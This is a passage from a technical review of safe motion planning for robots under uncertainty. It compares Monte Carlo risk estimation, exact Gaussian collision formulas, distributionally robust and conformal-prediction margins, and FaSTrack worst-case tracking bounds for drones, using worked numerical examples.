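| Waypoints treated as independent | 20.35% | 11.68% |
| Conditional approximation | 2.04% | 0.59% |

The sum was 22 times too high in one case and 19 times too high in the other. The conditional approximation was too high by a factor of two in one case and about 10% too low in the other. In a separate comparison with more waypoints, it was off by a factor of five or more. The double integrator stayed below its 1% limit because the shortcuts used for the other robots were not available. Its risk therefore changed in jumps, and the algorithm kept the last path whose risk was below the limit.

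On one 2.0 GHz processor, planning in 3D took about 5 seconds for the single integrator and about 14 seconds for the double integrator. These times exclude up to 21 seconds of preparation that the planner can do in advance. A whole planning run used about 1,700 to 3,000 simulations. Without the two techniques, it would take about 38,000 simulations to establish with 95% confidence that a single path's risk lies between 0.9% and 1.1%.

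A planner that overestimates the risk 22-fold has to bring the true risk down to about 0.045% to satisfy a 1% limit. Because Gaussian probabilities fall so quickly with distance, this takes only 5 cm of extra clearance at the wall, 16.6 cm instead of 11.6 cm. That hardly matters in open space, but in a doorway the robot needs the extra 5 cm on both sides, and the planner may find no way through.

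The 2015 techniques work for linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a robot treated as a single point. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) extends them to nonlinear dynamics and solid bodies. The method adjusts the mix of altered noise as results come in, and it can keep some unaltered noise in the mix to catch unanticipated collisions. For a simulated 13-second aeroplane flight with a collision probability of 0.4%, it gave a usable estimate in 1 to 2 seconds, using fewer than 500 simulations.

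### Exact formulas for Gaussian errors

Planners that improve a path in small steps need a risk formula they can evaluate quickly, so simulation is hard to combine with them. For round objects, there is an exact formula. If a robot of radius r and an obstacle of radius s both have Gaussian position errors, the vector w between their centres is also Gaussian, with a covariance equal to the sum of theirs. They collide when |w|² ≤ (r + s)². In *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023) write the probability of this as an infinite series and stop once the remaining error is small enough. Their slowest example needed 16 terms and 0.04 seconds. Their earlier paper, *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021), does the same for ellipsoids.

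The formula for round objects also covers errors in the obstacle's position, whereas Monte Carlo Motion Planning assumes the map is correct. Approximations can be far off even at a single point. In one comparison, the true collision probability was 4.62%, the series gave 4.61%, and three older approximations gave 5.84%, 9.60% and 33.26%. In another, with a small robot just touching a small obstacle and little uncertainty about their positions, the true probability was 14.82%, and the same three approximations gave 0.46%, 50% and 0.61%.

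The two very low figures come from methods that treat the probability density as constant across the robot's body. This approximation is reasonable only if the robot is small compared with the uncertainty in its position. Under the 9% limit used in the comparison, both methods would have accepted a position with a 15% collision risk.

A common shortcut is to enlarge both objects by three standard deviations and forbid any overlap. *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2021) compared this with a tighter bound for a simulated robot passing one obstacle. With accurate sensors, the shortcut produced a path of 3.31 m and the tighter bound one of 3.28 m. When the sensor noise was four times as large, the lengths were 4.26 m and 3.71 m.

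These formulas give the risk at one moment, and Thomas and colleagues apply the limit to each configuration separately. A robot with a 1% collision risk at each of 100 configurations could have a total risk anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the planner still has to account for the whole path even when the formula for each point is exact.

### When the assumed error is wrong

Both simulation and exact formulas depend on an assumed error size. Suppose the engineer measured a standard deviation of 5 cm on a smooth floor, but the robot drives on a worn floor where the standard deviation is 7.5 cm. The clearance of 11.6 cm is then 1.55 standard deviations, and the probability of touching the wall is 6% instead of 1%.

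| Actual error | Risk at 11.6 cm | Risk at 18.6 cm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 5 cm, as assumed | 1% | 0.01% |
| σ = 7.5 cm | 6% | 0.7% |
| σ = 10 cm | 12% | 3% |
| σ = 5 cm, plus a constant 5 cm towards the wall | 9% | 0.3% |

The larger clearance is safer in every row, but its calculated risk is off by a larger factor. When σ is 7.5 cm, the actual risk is 6 times the calculated risk at a clearance of 11.6 cm and 66 times at 18.6 cm. A very small calculated probability is therefore less trustworthy than a moderate one, because it depends on rare errors that the engineer has seldom or never observed.

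The last row shows the effect of a model error, such as a badly calibrated camera. The 5 cm offset is no larger than the typical random error, but it raises the risk ninefold. Running more simulations would not reveal the offset, because they draw their errors from the same wrong distribution. The standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate measures only the uncertainty from using a limited number of simulations.

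The clearance a robot needs also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Real errors may occasionally be large, such as when a wheel slips, even though a Gaussian with the same standard deviation would make errors of that size almost impossible. Janson and colleagues note that with such heavier tails, clearance would have to change more to produce the same change in risk. Their simulations could in principle use any distribution, but they left open whether the techniques that make the simulations fast would still work.

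### Planning for a family of distributions

Distributionally robust planning requires the collision probability to stay below the limit for every distribution in a family, called an ambiguity set, so the engineer does not need to know the true distribution.

The family can consist of all distributions with a given mean and variance, or with means and variances in a given range. *Efficient Probabilistic Planning with Maximum-Coverage Distributionally Robust Backward Reachable Trees* (2025) calls this a Chebyshev ambiguity set. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability of an error of at least k standard deviations in one direction is at most 1/(1 + k²), whatever the shape of the distribution. A 1% bound requires k = √99, or about 9.95. At the wall, the clearance grows from 11.6 cm to almost 50 cm, which is more than most robots can keep from every obstacle. With the larger clearance,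 the worst-case risk rises only to 2.2% if σ is really 7.5 cm.

Recorded data can narrow the family of distributions. Many recent methods use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance you must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The family then contains every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the distribution of recorded errors.

Finding the worst member is simple. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 recorded errors and the radius is 0.1 cm, which allows 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 cm of total movement. If none of the recorded errors would cause a collision, but the 20 closest to doing so are each 5 cm short of the wall, moving those 20 to the wall uses all 100 cm, so the worst-case risk is 20/1,000, or 2%. With more data, a smaller radius is enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, so the robot needs less extra caution.

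*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner of this kind with two older ones that rely on means and variances. On open maps, all three nearly always found a path, and the older planners were often faster. In a narrow passage with Gaussian noise, the older planners never found a path within five minutes, while the new one always did, in 24 seconds on average. On random maps with non-Gaussian noise, the older planners found a path in 3% and 9% of runs and the new one in 76%. Simulated runs of the resulting paths succeeded 99–100% of the time.

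The method needs a lot of data. The tests used 100 million samples, which are easy to generate in simulation, but a real robot recording one trajectory every ten seconds would need about 32 years to collect them. The method also requires a known limit on the size of disturbances. The robot's dynamics must be linear, or a controller must be able to make them behave linearly.

*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, November 2026) removed the restriction to linear dynamics. Its planner has to carry the family of distributions forward through the robot's equations of motion, and each step can multiply the family's radius by a factor that depends on how strongly the robot amplifies small differences. For a simulated tractor with a trailer, this factor was 1.21. Over the roughly 90 steps of the task, it would enlarge the radius about 28 million times, so no path could pass the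 test.

The planner therefore stops at intermediate points, runs fresh noise samples through the model up to each one, and builds a new, tight family there. It solved all five simulated benchmarks every time with this step, in 0.08 to 56 seconds, and none without it. In 5,000 simulations of each plan there were no collisions, which puts the actual risk below about 0.06% with 95% confidence.

Other versions deal with moving obstacles and with vehicles that are not round. In *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025) use past data to learn how an obstacle's movement depends on the robot's own. In simulation, their planner avoided collisions more often than versions that lacked this information or did not plan for a worst case. *U-OBCA* (2026) applies chance constraints to vehicles and obstacles with polygonal outlines when the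 poses of both are uncertain.

The guarantees from Gracia and colleagues and from Figueiredo and colleagues apply to each time step, not to the whole path. A 1% limit at each of 90 steps would by itself allow a total collision risk of up to 90%, although the simulated paths were far safer.

Both methods also assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent and come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A worn tyre that pulls the robot to the left for an entire trip makes the disturbances dependent, and a camera bracket that bends after the recording changes their distribution. Conformal prediction, which sets a margin directly from past prediction errors, also relies on new cases resembling old ones. A planner can avoid probabilities by assuming a fixed worst-case error, but it is then safe only if the real error stays within that bound.

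## A balancing robot that sets its clearance from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. It does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) uses conformal prediction to steer a robot that balances on a ball among moving obstacles. The planner predicts where each obstacle will be over the next 2.5 seconds and widens the obstacle by a radius calculated from earlier errors. Vu and Nguyen tested the planner only in simulation, where the robot avoided all collisions in 30 short runs but not in a longer one.

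### Turning past errors into a margin

The usual version, split conformal prediction, divides the recorded data in two. One part is used to train the predictor, and the other, the calibration set, is used to measure its errors. Errors on the training part would be misleadingly small because training fits the predictor to those cases.

For a prediction one second ahead, the engineer

1. runs the predictor on each of the n calibration cases and measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position,
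2. sorts the n errors from smallest to largest,
3. chooses α, the share of new predictions that may be off by more than the margin,
4. takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error as the margin, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, the planner sets the clearance to the 95th smallest error, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 30 cm, the planner widens the obstacle by 30 cm.

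If the new case resembles the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th when all 100 errors are ordered from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. This probability depends only on rank, so occasional very large errors don't change it. A worse predictor has the same guarantee but needs a larger margin.

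The margin also covers systematic errors, such as a constant camera offset, as long as they were present during calibration. If the engineer calibrates with the same camera and measures the true positions independently, every recorded error includes the offset, so the margin accounts for it.

### Covering a whole plan

A plan needs a margin for every future step. Safe-Ballbot follows the approach developed in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022), which uses the union bound to divide the allowed risk equally among the steps. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets α = 0.0025.

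Such a small α requires more data. The engineer needs at least 399 calibration cases, because with fewer, the rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9975⌉ exceeds n and the rule gives an infinite margin. With exactly 399, the margin at each step is the largest recorded error, so a single unusual recording can determine it.

Lindemann and colleagues combine these margins with model predictive control, in which the robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. They predicted the movements of simulated pedestrians with a neural network and calibrated it on 2,000 trajectories. In 498 of 500 new trajectories (99.6%), all pedestrians stayed within the margins for all 20 steps. The target was 95%, so the margins were larger than necessary.

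In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. The car broke the safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs, fewer than the 5 the guarantee allowed. But the guarantee assumes that the planner finds a permissible path at every step, and in this test the planner could relax the constraint when it found none. The researchers also used the smallest of several calculated radii and calibrated for only 30 steps of a 60-step trip, because they had too little data for more. The result is encouraging, but it does not test the guarantee under the conditions assumed in its proof.

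### The ball-balancing robot

Safe-Ballbot balances on a single ball turned by three motorised wheels. It must lean before it can speed up or slow down. Its balance controller keeps the lean below 5.73°, but because the controller allows for model error, the robot can hold a steady lean of only about 3° in some directions. The planner therefore limits acceleration to 0.26 m/s², which needs a lean of 2.8°. When Vu and Nguyen based the acceleration limit on 5.73° instead, the robot lagged up to 39 cm behind its plan and failed to reach the goal in one of four scenarios.

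This low acceleration makes prediction errors more serious. From its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot needs at least 1.9 seconds and 48 cm to stop, so it has to start evading an obstacle early, when it is still hard to predict where the obstacle will go.

Every 0.1 seconds, the predictor fits a constant speed and direction to the last five observed positions of each obstacle and extends that motion 25 steps ahead. To calibrate it, Vu and Nguyen simulated 200 obstacle trajectories and compared predictions with actual positions at 20 moments in each, which gave 4,000 errors for each of the 25 steps. They chose α = 0.1.

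The obstacles are discs with a radius of 25 cm, and the robot also has a radius of 25 cm. The planner adds 10 cm for deviations from the planned path and the conformal radius q<sub>k</sub> for step k:

planned distance between centres ≥ 25 + 25 + 10 + q<sub>k</sub> cm

| Time ahead | Conformal radius | Planned distance between centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 1.7 cm | at least 62 cm |
| 1 s | 18 cm | at least 78 cm |
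| 2.5 s | 61 cm | at least 121 cm |

If the obstacle is within q<sub>k</sub> of its predicted position, the robot's planned position is at least 60 cm from the obstacle's centre, which leaves 10 cm for tracking errors.

Another constraint makes the robot approach obstacles gradually. The planner calculates a value that is zero at the widened obstacle's edge and grows with distance, and lets this value fall by at most 20% per step. Because the widened radii grow with every step into the future, the value can fall faster than that even if the robot stands still. There may then be no plan that satisfies the constraint, so the planner can violate it, with a heavy penalty added to the objective it minimises. This happened at about 5% of the planning times in the 30 short runs, and the clearance guarantee does not cover those plans.

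### Results in simulation

Vu and Nguyen compared three versions of the planner. One used the obstacles' actual future movements, one used only the predictions, and one added the conformal radii to the predictions. Negative clearances mean the robot overlapped an obstacle.

| Test | Future known | Predictions alone | With conformal radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One obstacle that turns sharply: smallest clearance | 14.1 cm | −4.1 cm | 0.8 cm |
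| 30 runs with two obstacles: runs with a collision | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The same 30 runs: median of the smallest clearances | 13.1 cm | 6.5 cm | 28.0 cm |
| One run with four obstacles: smallest clearance | 9.0 cm | −1.4 cm | 19.4 cm |
| One 90-second run with three obstacles: collisions | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The radii clearly helped, though they made the robot take wider detours. However, 30 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10% per run (at 95% confidence).

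The collision in the 90-second run is consistent with the guarantee, which allows each obstacle to be outside its radius in 10% of cases at every step. Keeping an obstacle inside its radius for all 25 steps of a plan in at least 90% of cases would require α = 0.004 and larger radii, which Vu and Nguyen did not test. Even that guarantee would cover only one obstacle and one plan, and the robot made 900 plans during the run.

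Conformal prediction also covers only the prediction error. Vu and Nguyen chose the 10 cm allowance for tracking errors from experience. In 50 other runs, the planner was given the obstacles' future paths, and the robot strayed up to 12 cm from its plan during evasive manoeuvres. It never hit anything, but its clearance once shrank to 3.1 cm.

### What the 95% averages over

The probability in the guarantee accounts for randomness in both the calibration set and the new case. If an engineer repeatedly collected a fresh calibration set, calculated the margin and tested it on one new case, the error would stay within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

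A robot uses the same calibration set for every later case, and that set may contain too few large errors. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the share of new errors that the margin covers follows a Beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. The average coverage is 95%, but about one calibration set in twenty produces a margin that covers less than 91% of new errors. A larger set reduces this variation. Engineers can also use a smaller α, chosen so that the desired coverage holds for, say, 99% of possible calibration sets.

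The 95% guarantee is also an average over scenes, so safety in some scenes can be lower. Suppose that nine in ten recorded scenes are quiet corridors, where the margin is always large enough, and one in ten is a busy crossing, where it is large enough half the time. The average is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, which meets the guarantee. But a robot that operates only at the crossing would have too small a margin half the time.

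In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) therefore vary the margin along the path. A small neural network computes a margin for each waypoint from 20 features, such as passage width and obstacle density, and a calibration step adds a fixed correction. In five simulated environments with degraded sensing, the robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% for one fixed conformal margin, and its detours added 4.5% to the path length rather than 12.2%. The margin suits each situation better, but the formal guarantee still holds only on average across situations.

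### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The rank argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. This holds for independent errors from the same distribution but often fails for errors from a robot in use.

Safe-Ballbot's calibration already departs slightly from this assumption, because the 20 errors from one trajectory are related. This did little harm, as the radii covered 89.3% to 91.0% of errors on new trajectories of the same kind. Movements unlike those in the calibration data, where obstacles never moved faster than 0.45 m/s, were a bigger problem. Even with the conformal radii, the planner failed when an obstacle made the sharp turn at 0.5 m/s, or within 0.8 seconds. For the 90-second run, where obstacles turned back at the edge of an arena, Vu and Nguyen had to recalibrate, and the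 largest radius rose from 61 to 72 cm.

People are a harder problem because they react to the robot. Suppose the calibration data come from people crossing a hall with no robot in it. Once a robot drives through, some people will stop or step aside, and the predictor will make its largest errors when the robot is close. New recordings with the robot present would help, but margins set from those recordings would change how the robot drives, and so how people react.

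Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not change how pedestrians walk, and they acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the robot gets too close. The moving obstacles in their tests and in Safe-Ballbot's ignore the robot, so neither set of tests measures how much coverage would drop among real people.

A similar problem arises even if nothing in the room moves, because an obstacle detector's errors depend on where the robot stands. If an engineer records the errors along the robot's usual paths and widens the detected obstacles to allow for them, the robot then takes different paths. It sees the obstacles from new angles, and the detector makes errors that the recorded ones do not represent. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift.

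### One error per room

Dixit and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole rooms. Their detector is a pretrained neural network that draws a box around each object it finds. For each calibration room, they calculate how much the boxes must grow to contain all the visible objects from every sampled robot position. This worst case is the room's single error. They sort the errors from all the rooms and use the conformal rule to choose a margin from the list. The guarantee still holds if a new planner visits different positions, provided that the samples represent those positions and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms.

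The researchers tested the method on a four-legged robot in an 8-by-8-metre room, with chairs in 30 different arrangements. They set a target of 85% safety and calibrated the method using simulated rooms. For comparison, they calibrated a second version on errors averaged over positions.

| | Worst position in each room | Average over positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin added to the boxes | 73 cm | 2 cm |
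| Arrangements without a collision | 90% | 50% |

The averaged version also wrongly marked part of an obstacle as free space in every arrangement. With 30 arrangements, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% result is about 73% to 98%. The test therefore strongly favours the worst-case calibration but is too small to confirm the 85% target.

A permanent margin of 73 cm would block many gaps, so as the robot moves, it marks as occupied only the area where the widened boxes from every viewpoint so far overlap. This is safe because the guarantee covers all sampled positions at once, and if every box contains the chair, their overlap does too. The method applies only to obstacles that stay still.

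Conformal prediction can measure error as a scaling factor instead of a distance. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) fit ellipsoids to noisy sensor points and record the factor by which each ellipsoid must grow to contain the obstacle's true points.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the labels on a robot's map. The simulated robot must stay 4 m away from people but only 0.5 m from trees, so it could pass too close to a person whom the map labels as a tree. The map gives each square a probability for every label. The planner considers all labels with probabilities above a threshold set by conformal prediction, and keeps the largest distance that any of them requires. If this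 leaves no path to the goal, the robot looks around to rule out some labels. As in Dixit and colleagues' method, the threshold is calculated from the worst error in each calibration environment, here taken over ten paths.

With 50 calibration environments and a target of 90%, the robot completed 97% of its missions in 61 new environments. It completed 77% when the planner treated the map's probabilities as correct and 66% when the planner used the most likely label.

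Sundarsingh and colleagues then changed the lighting and the number and positions of the trees, without recalibrating. The labels kept always included the true one in 49 of 61 environments (80%), down from 55 (90%) and below the target. The drop is small enough that some of it may be chance. Missions still succeeded 93% of the time, because a missing label matters only if the robot passes nearby.

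### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. After each prediction, it enlarges the margin if the error exceeded it and shrinks the margin slightly otherwise. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies this method to robot planning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines it with a planner that keeps a belief, and uses the adaptive margins to rule out unsafe actions.

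In the version by Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, a factor λ scales the margin:

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> · exp(κ(e<sub>t</sub> − α))

Here e<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and κ sets how fast the margin adjusts. With κ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, each miss enlarges the margin by about 10%, and each success shrinks it by 0.5%. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the margin settles where about 5% of errors exceed it.

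The robot begins with ordinary conformal margins and collects a batch of new errors. It then uses a statistical test to compare their distribution with that of the calibration errors, and switches to the adaptive rule if the two differ. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so a change in rare, large errors is hard to detect. If the share of errors above the margin doubles from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes, the gap is 0.05. Detecting that takes roughly 700 independent errors, or more than a minute of driving at ten predictions per second.

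The adaptive rule also has a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average share of misses over a long period. A robot could meet a 5% target over 1,000 steps with 50 misses in a row at one crowded doorway. The margin grows only after a miss, which may be too late if the robot was close to a person at the time. Liang and colleagues show individual simulated runs, including one where a planner without adaptive margins collides and theirs does not, but they don't report collision rates over many runs.

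## A drone that plans with a simplified model and a worst-case error bound

Conformal margins come from recorded errors, and some new errors will exceed them. A worst-case margin comes instead from equations of motion and a fixed limit on disturbances such as wind. If the equations are right and the disturbances stay within the limit, the robot never strays from its plan by more than the margin. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), short for Fast and Safe Tracking, describes such a method for drones. A fast planner moves an imaginary point that can change its velocity instantly, and a controller makes the drone, which has more complex dynamics, follow that point.

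### The bound in one dimension

Suppose a drone follows a point along a line, and e is its distance from the point. The controller reduces the error at a rate proportional to its size, while wind w pushes the drone away:

e′ = −ke + w, with |w| ≤ 0.3 m/s and k = 2 per second

At an error of 0.15 m, the controller's correction is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 m/s, which cancels the strongest wind. An error that starts within 0.15 m therefore stays within that bound. Doubling the disturbance doubles the bound to 0.3 m.

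This argument needs no probability distribution, and the bound holds for the whole flight even if the wind always blows from one side.

Doubling k would halve the bound, but a real drone accelerates by tilting, and its tilt is limited. A better model is a mass with a maximum acceleration a, which wind can shift at a speed of up to d. The planner's point moves at up to b and can reverse instantly. The worst moment for a reversal is when the drone has just matched the point's speed and the wind turns too. The drone then has to remove a relative speed of 2(b + d), which takes a distance of 4(b + d)²/2a. In that distance it passes from R on one side of the point to R on the other, so

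R = (b + d)²/a

With a = 2 m/s² and d = 0.1 m/s, the bound is 18 cm if the point moves at up to 0.5 m/s and about 60 cm at 1 m/s, so planning for higher speeds requires much more room.

### A game between the planner and the drone

Herbert and colleagues' drone model has ten states: three for position, three for velocity, and a tilt angle and a tilt rate in each of two directions. The planning model has only the three position coordinates. Subtracting the planner's state p from the drone's state s gives the relative state r:

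r = s − Qp  
r′ = g(r, u<sub>s</sub>, u<sub>p</sub>, d)

The matrix Q fills the planner's missing states with zeros. The drone's command is u<sub>s</sub>, the planner's is u<sub>p</sub>, and d is the wind. Because r describes the drone only relative to the moving point, engineers can calculate the bound without a map, and the bound applies to any path.

The calculation treats tracking as a pursuit-evasion game. One player controls the drone and minimises the tracking error, while the other controls both the planner's point and the wind and maximises it. Because the resulting bound covers the worst possible planner, it also covers every real planner, even though real planners are not designed to escape the drone.

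The value function V(r) is the largest error that will ever occur from state r if both players choose optimally. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates it on a grid of relative states. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Give each grid point its present error l(r), such as the distance between the drone and the planned point.
2. Look one short time step Δt ahead. For each drone command, find the planner movement and wind that lead to the highest value, and choose the command for which this value is lowest.
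3. Store the larger of that value and l(r):

V<sub>new</sub>(r) = max { l(r), min<sub>u<sub>s</sub></sub> max<sub>u<sub>p</sub>, d</sub> V<sub>old</sub>(r + g Δt) }

4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The tracking error bound is the set of states where V is within a small numerical tolerance of its lowest value. In the one-dimensional example, V is 0.15 m for every error up to 0.15 m, because a steady wind can push the error to 0.15 m from any of these starting points. V is higher for larger errors. With the best commands, V never rises, because the worst error still to come cannot exceed the worst error over the whole flight. A drone that starts inside the set can therefore stay there.

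If the planner's point can outrun the drone, the values never converge. The journal version of *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) handles this case with an error bound that grows for times further in the future.

### What happens in flight

The drone carries V and its gradient as lookup tables. In every control cycle, the software enlarges the sensed obstacles by the error bound, and the planner moves its point around them. The software then looks up the drone's relative state in the tables. Near the edge of the bound, the gradient table gives the command that best counters the worst case. Further inside, any controller may fly the drone, such as one that saves energy.

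The bound also determines how far the drone's sensor must reach. An obstacle has to appear on the map before the point comes within one bound of it, and the drone may be one bound away from the point. Herbert and colleagues therefore require a sensing range of twice the bound plus the distance the point covers in one step. With their bound of 0.81 m and a step of 5 cm, that is 1.67 m, and their simulated sensor reached 2 m. The point can stop instantly if nothing ahead is safe. Planning models that cannot stop instantly need additional safeguards.

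### Simulations and a hardware flight

*Planning, Fast and Slow* (Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues, 2017) also describes flying a real drone with this method. The table lists computing times for this flight and for the simulations.

| Source | Vehicle and planner states | Error bound | Offline computation | Planning and control in flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert and colleagues | Drone 10, planner 3 | 0.81 m | Not reported | 25 ms per cycle |
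| Chen and colleagues | Drone 10, planner 3 | 0.9 m | 12 hours | About 10 ms per cycle |
| Chen and colleagues | Car 5, planner 3 | 0.065 length units | 23 hours | 68 ms per cycle |
| Chen and colleagues | Drone 8, planner 4 | 1.11 m, growing with time | 30 hours | 0.37 s per new plan |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | Drone 6, planner 3 | Depends on planner speed | 4 min 15 s | Typically under 1 s per new plan |

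The tracking error stayed within the bound in every simulation shown, including one where the wind always blew in the worst direction. These runs illustrate the proof and check the software, but they use the same equations as the bound, so they cannot test whether those equations describe a real drone.

The hardware test used a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. Infrared cameras around the room measured its position about 235 times a second, and a computer sent it commands 100 times a second. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed well inside the bound, even when the bound changed size during the flight. In the matching simulation, a standard controller let the drone leave the bound near an obstacle, while the controller from the lookup table kept it inside. This was one demonstration under nearly ideal sensing, with no reported count of flights or failures.

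### When the assumed limits are wrong

The guarantee no longer holds if the disturbance exceeds its assumed limit. In the one-dimensional example, a wind of 0.45 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s can push the error to 0.225 m, 50% more than the planner allows for. The ten-state simulations limited the wind's effect to 0.1 m/s, which is more realistic for still indoor air than for outdoor flight. Assuming a higher limit is safer but makes the error bound larger, and if the disturbance is stronger than the drone's own acceleration, no finite bound exists.

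The drone model can also be wrong in ways the disturbance term does not cover. In the ten-state model, the drone can accelerate upwards at up to 3.6 m/s². A payload that adds 10% to its mass would reduce this to about 2.4 m/s², and the stored tables would no longer match the drone. The model's disturbances act only on velocity, so they cannot represent this loss of acceleration. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' six-state model also has disturbances in acceleration, which could cover a payload if engineers set the limit high enough.

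Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect sensing and a model that perfectly represents the drone. An obstacle mapped 10 cm from its true position uses up 10 cm of the margin. They propose bounding sensing errors too, and updating the value function in flight as the drone's model improves.

The growing bound adapts in a limited way. Each time it replans, the software measures the current error and uses the smallest stored bound that contains it. In the eight-state simulation, this cut the flight time from 14.6 seconds with a fixed bound to 13.4 seconds. The assumed wind limit stayed the same. Lowering that limit after a calm minute would be riskier, because the next gust may be stronger.

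### When the bound closes every passage

A bound of 0.81 m on each side rules out any gap narrower than 1.62 m, before adding the drone's own width. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) gives an example from a related method. With a poorly chosen planning model, the method could not compute a path for a simulated quadrotor from the far side of one obstacle after allowing for tracking error.

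The actual error is usually well below the margin. In Chen and colleagues' eight-state simulation, the position error stayed below 0.45 m, although the planner left a margin of at least 1.11 m, because neither the planner's motion nor the wind was as unfavorable as in the game's worst case.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues have the drone switch between planners with different top speeds. The software tries the fastest planner first and, if that planner's large error bound leaves no safe path, tries slower ones with smaller bounds. The drone therefore crosses open space quickly and slows down for narrow gaps.

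The drone can safely switch to a faster planner immediately because the faster planner's larger error bound contains the slower planner's bound. Before switching to a slower planner, the drone must reduce its error, and some vehicles need extra room to do so. For example, a car circling a point at its tightest turn has to leave the circle before it can get closer to the centre. The method calculates this extra room offline and checks it for collisions before allowing a switch. The six-state drone needs no extra room beyond the larger bound.

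Bohn, Hess and Hohmann (2025) reverse the calculation in *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation*. The engineer chooses a margin that fits the surroundings, and the method finds how fast the planner may move. For example, a 20 cm drone in a 50 cm gap has 15 cm to spare on each side. By the point-mass formula, with a = 2 m/s² and d = 0.1 m/s, the drone can keep to that margin if the planner's speed is at most √(2 × 0.15) − 0.1, or about 0.45 m/s.

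For more complex models, Bohn and colleagues trace only the boundary of the safe set, analytically or by numerical integration, instead of filling a whole grid. In their numerical example, this was orders of magnitude faster than FaSTrack, and they consider it fast enough to adjust the planner during operation. But they include no separate wind term in their game and assume the detailed model is accurate, so their method addresses the size of the margin more than the risk of wrong dynamics.

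They also object that FaSTrack's grid calculation does not guarantee that its bound is numerically accurate. The two ten-state results give some reason for caution. The 2021 version lets the drone tilt by 20° instead of 10°, with the same wind limit and planner speed, so the drone should be able to follow the planned path more closely. Yet its bound is larger, at 0.9 m instead of 0.81 m. The two papers measure the error differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but neither discusses it.

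### Why more states make the computation harder

Each additional state multiplies the number of grid points. The grid for the five-state car had 31 × 31 × 45 × 27 × 47 points, or about 55 million, and the computation took 23 hours. Chen and colleagues call five dimensions the practical limit. At the resolution they used for the drone, a single ten-dimensional grid would have about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> points.

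They avoid this by decomposing the model. Near hover, the model's sideways, forward and vertical movements do not affect one another, so the ten states split into two groups of four and one of two. Each four-state grid has about 6 million points. The results for the three groups combine into a box-shaped bound. The six-state drone's computing time is also short because its model splits into three pairs of position and velocity. Decomposition does not help when the movements strongly affect one another, as in a drone flying fast turns.

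Neural networks can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tests such an approximation on a ten-state game in which two vehicles chase a third. But a network may be wrong at points where nobody has tested it, and a single wrong region can invalidate a worst-case bound. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), for example, a learned safety filter meant to override unsafe commands kept only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs safe.

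Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, therefore combine learning with a systematic search for errors. They train a controller together with a function V whose value must fall whenever it is 1 or more, for every allowed planner command and disturbance. An error that starts where V is at most 1 can then never leave that region. Training also fits an ellipsoid around the region and shrinks the ellipsoid, which the planner uses as its margin.

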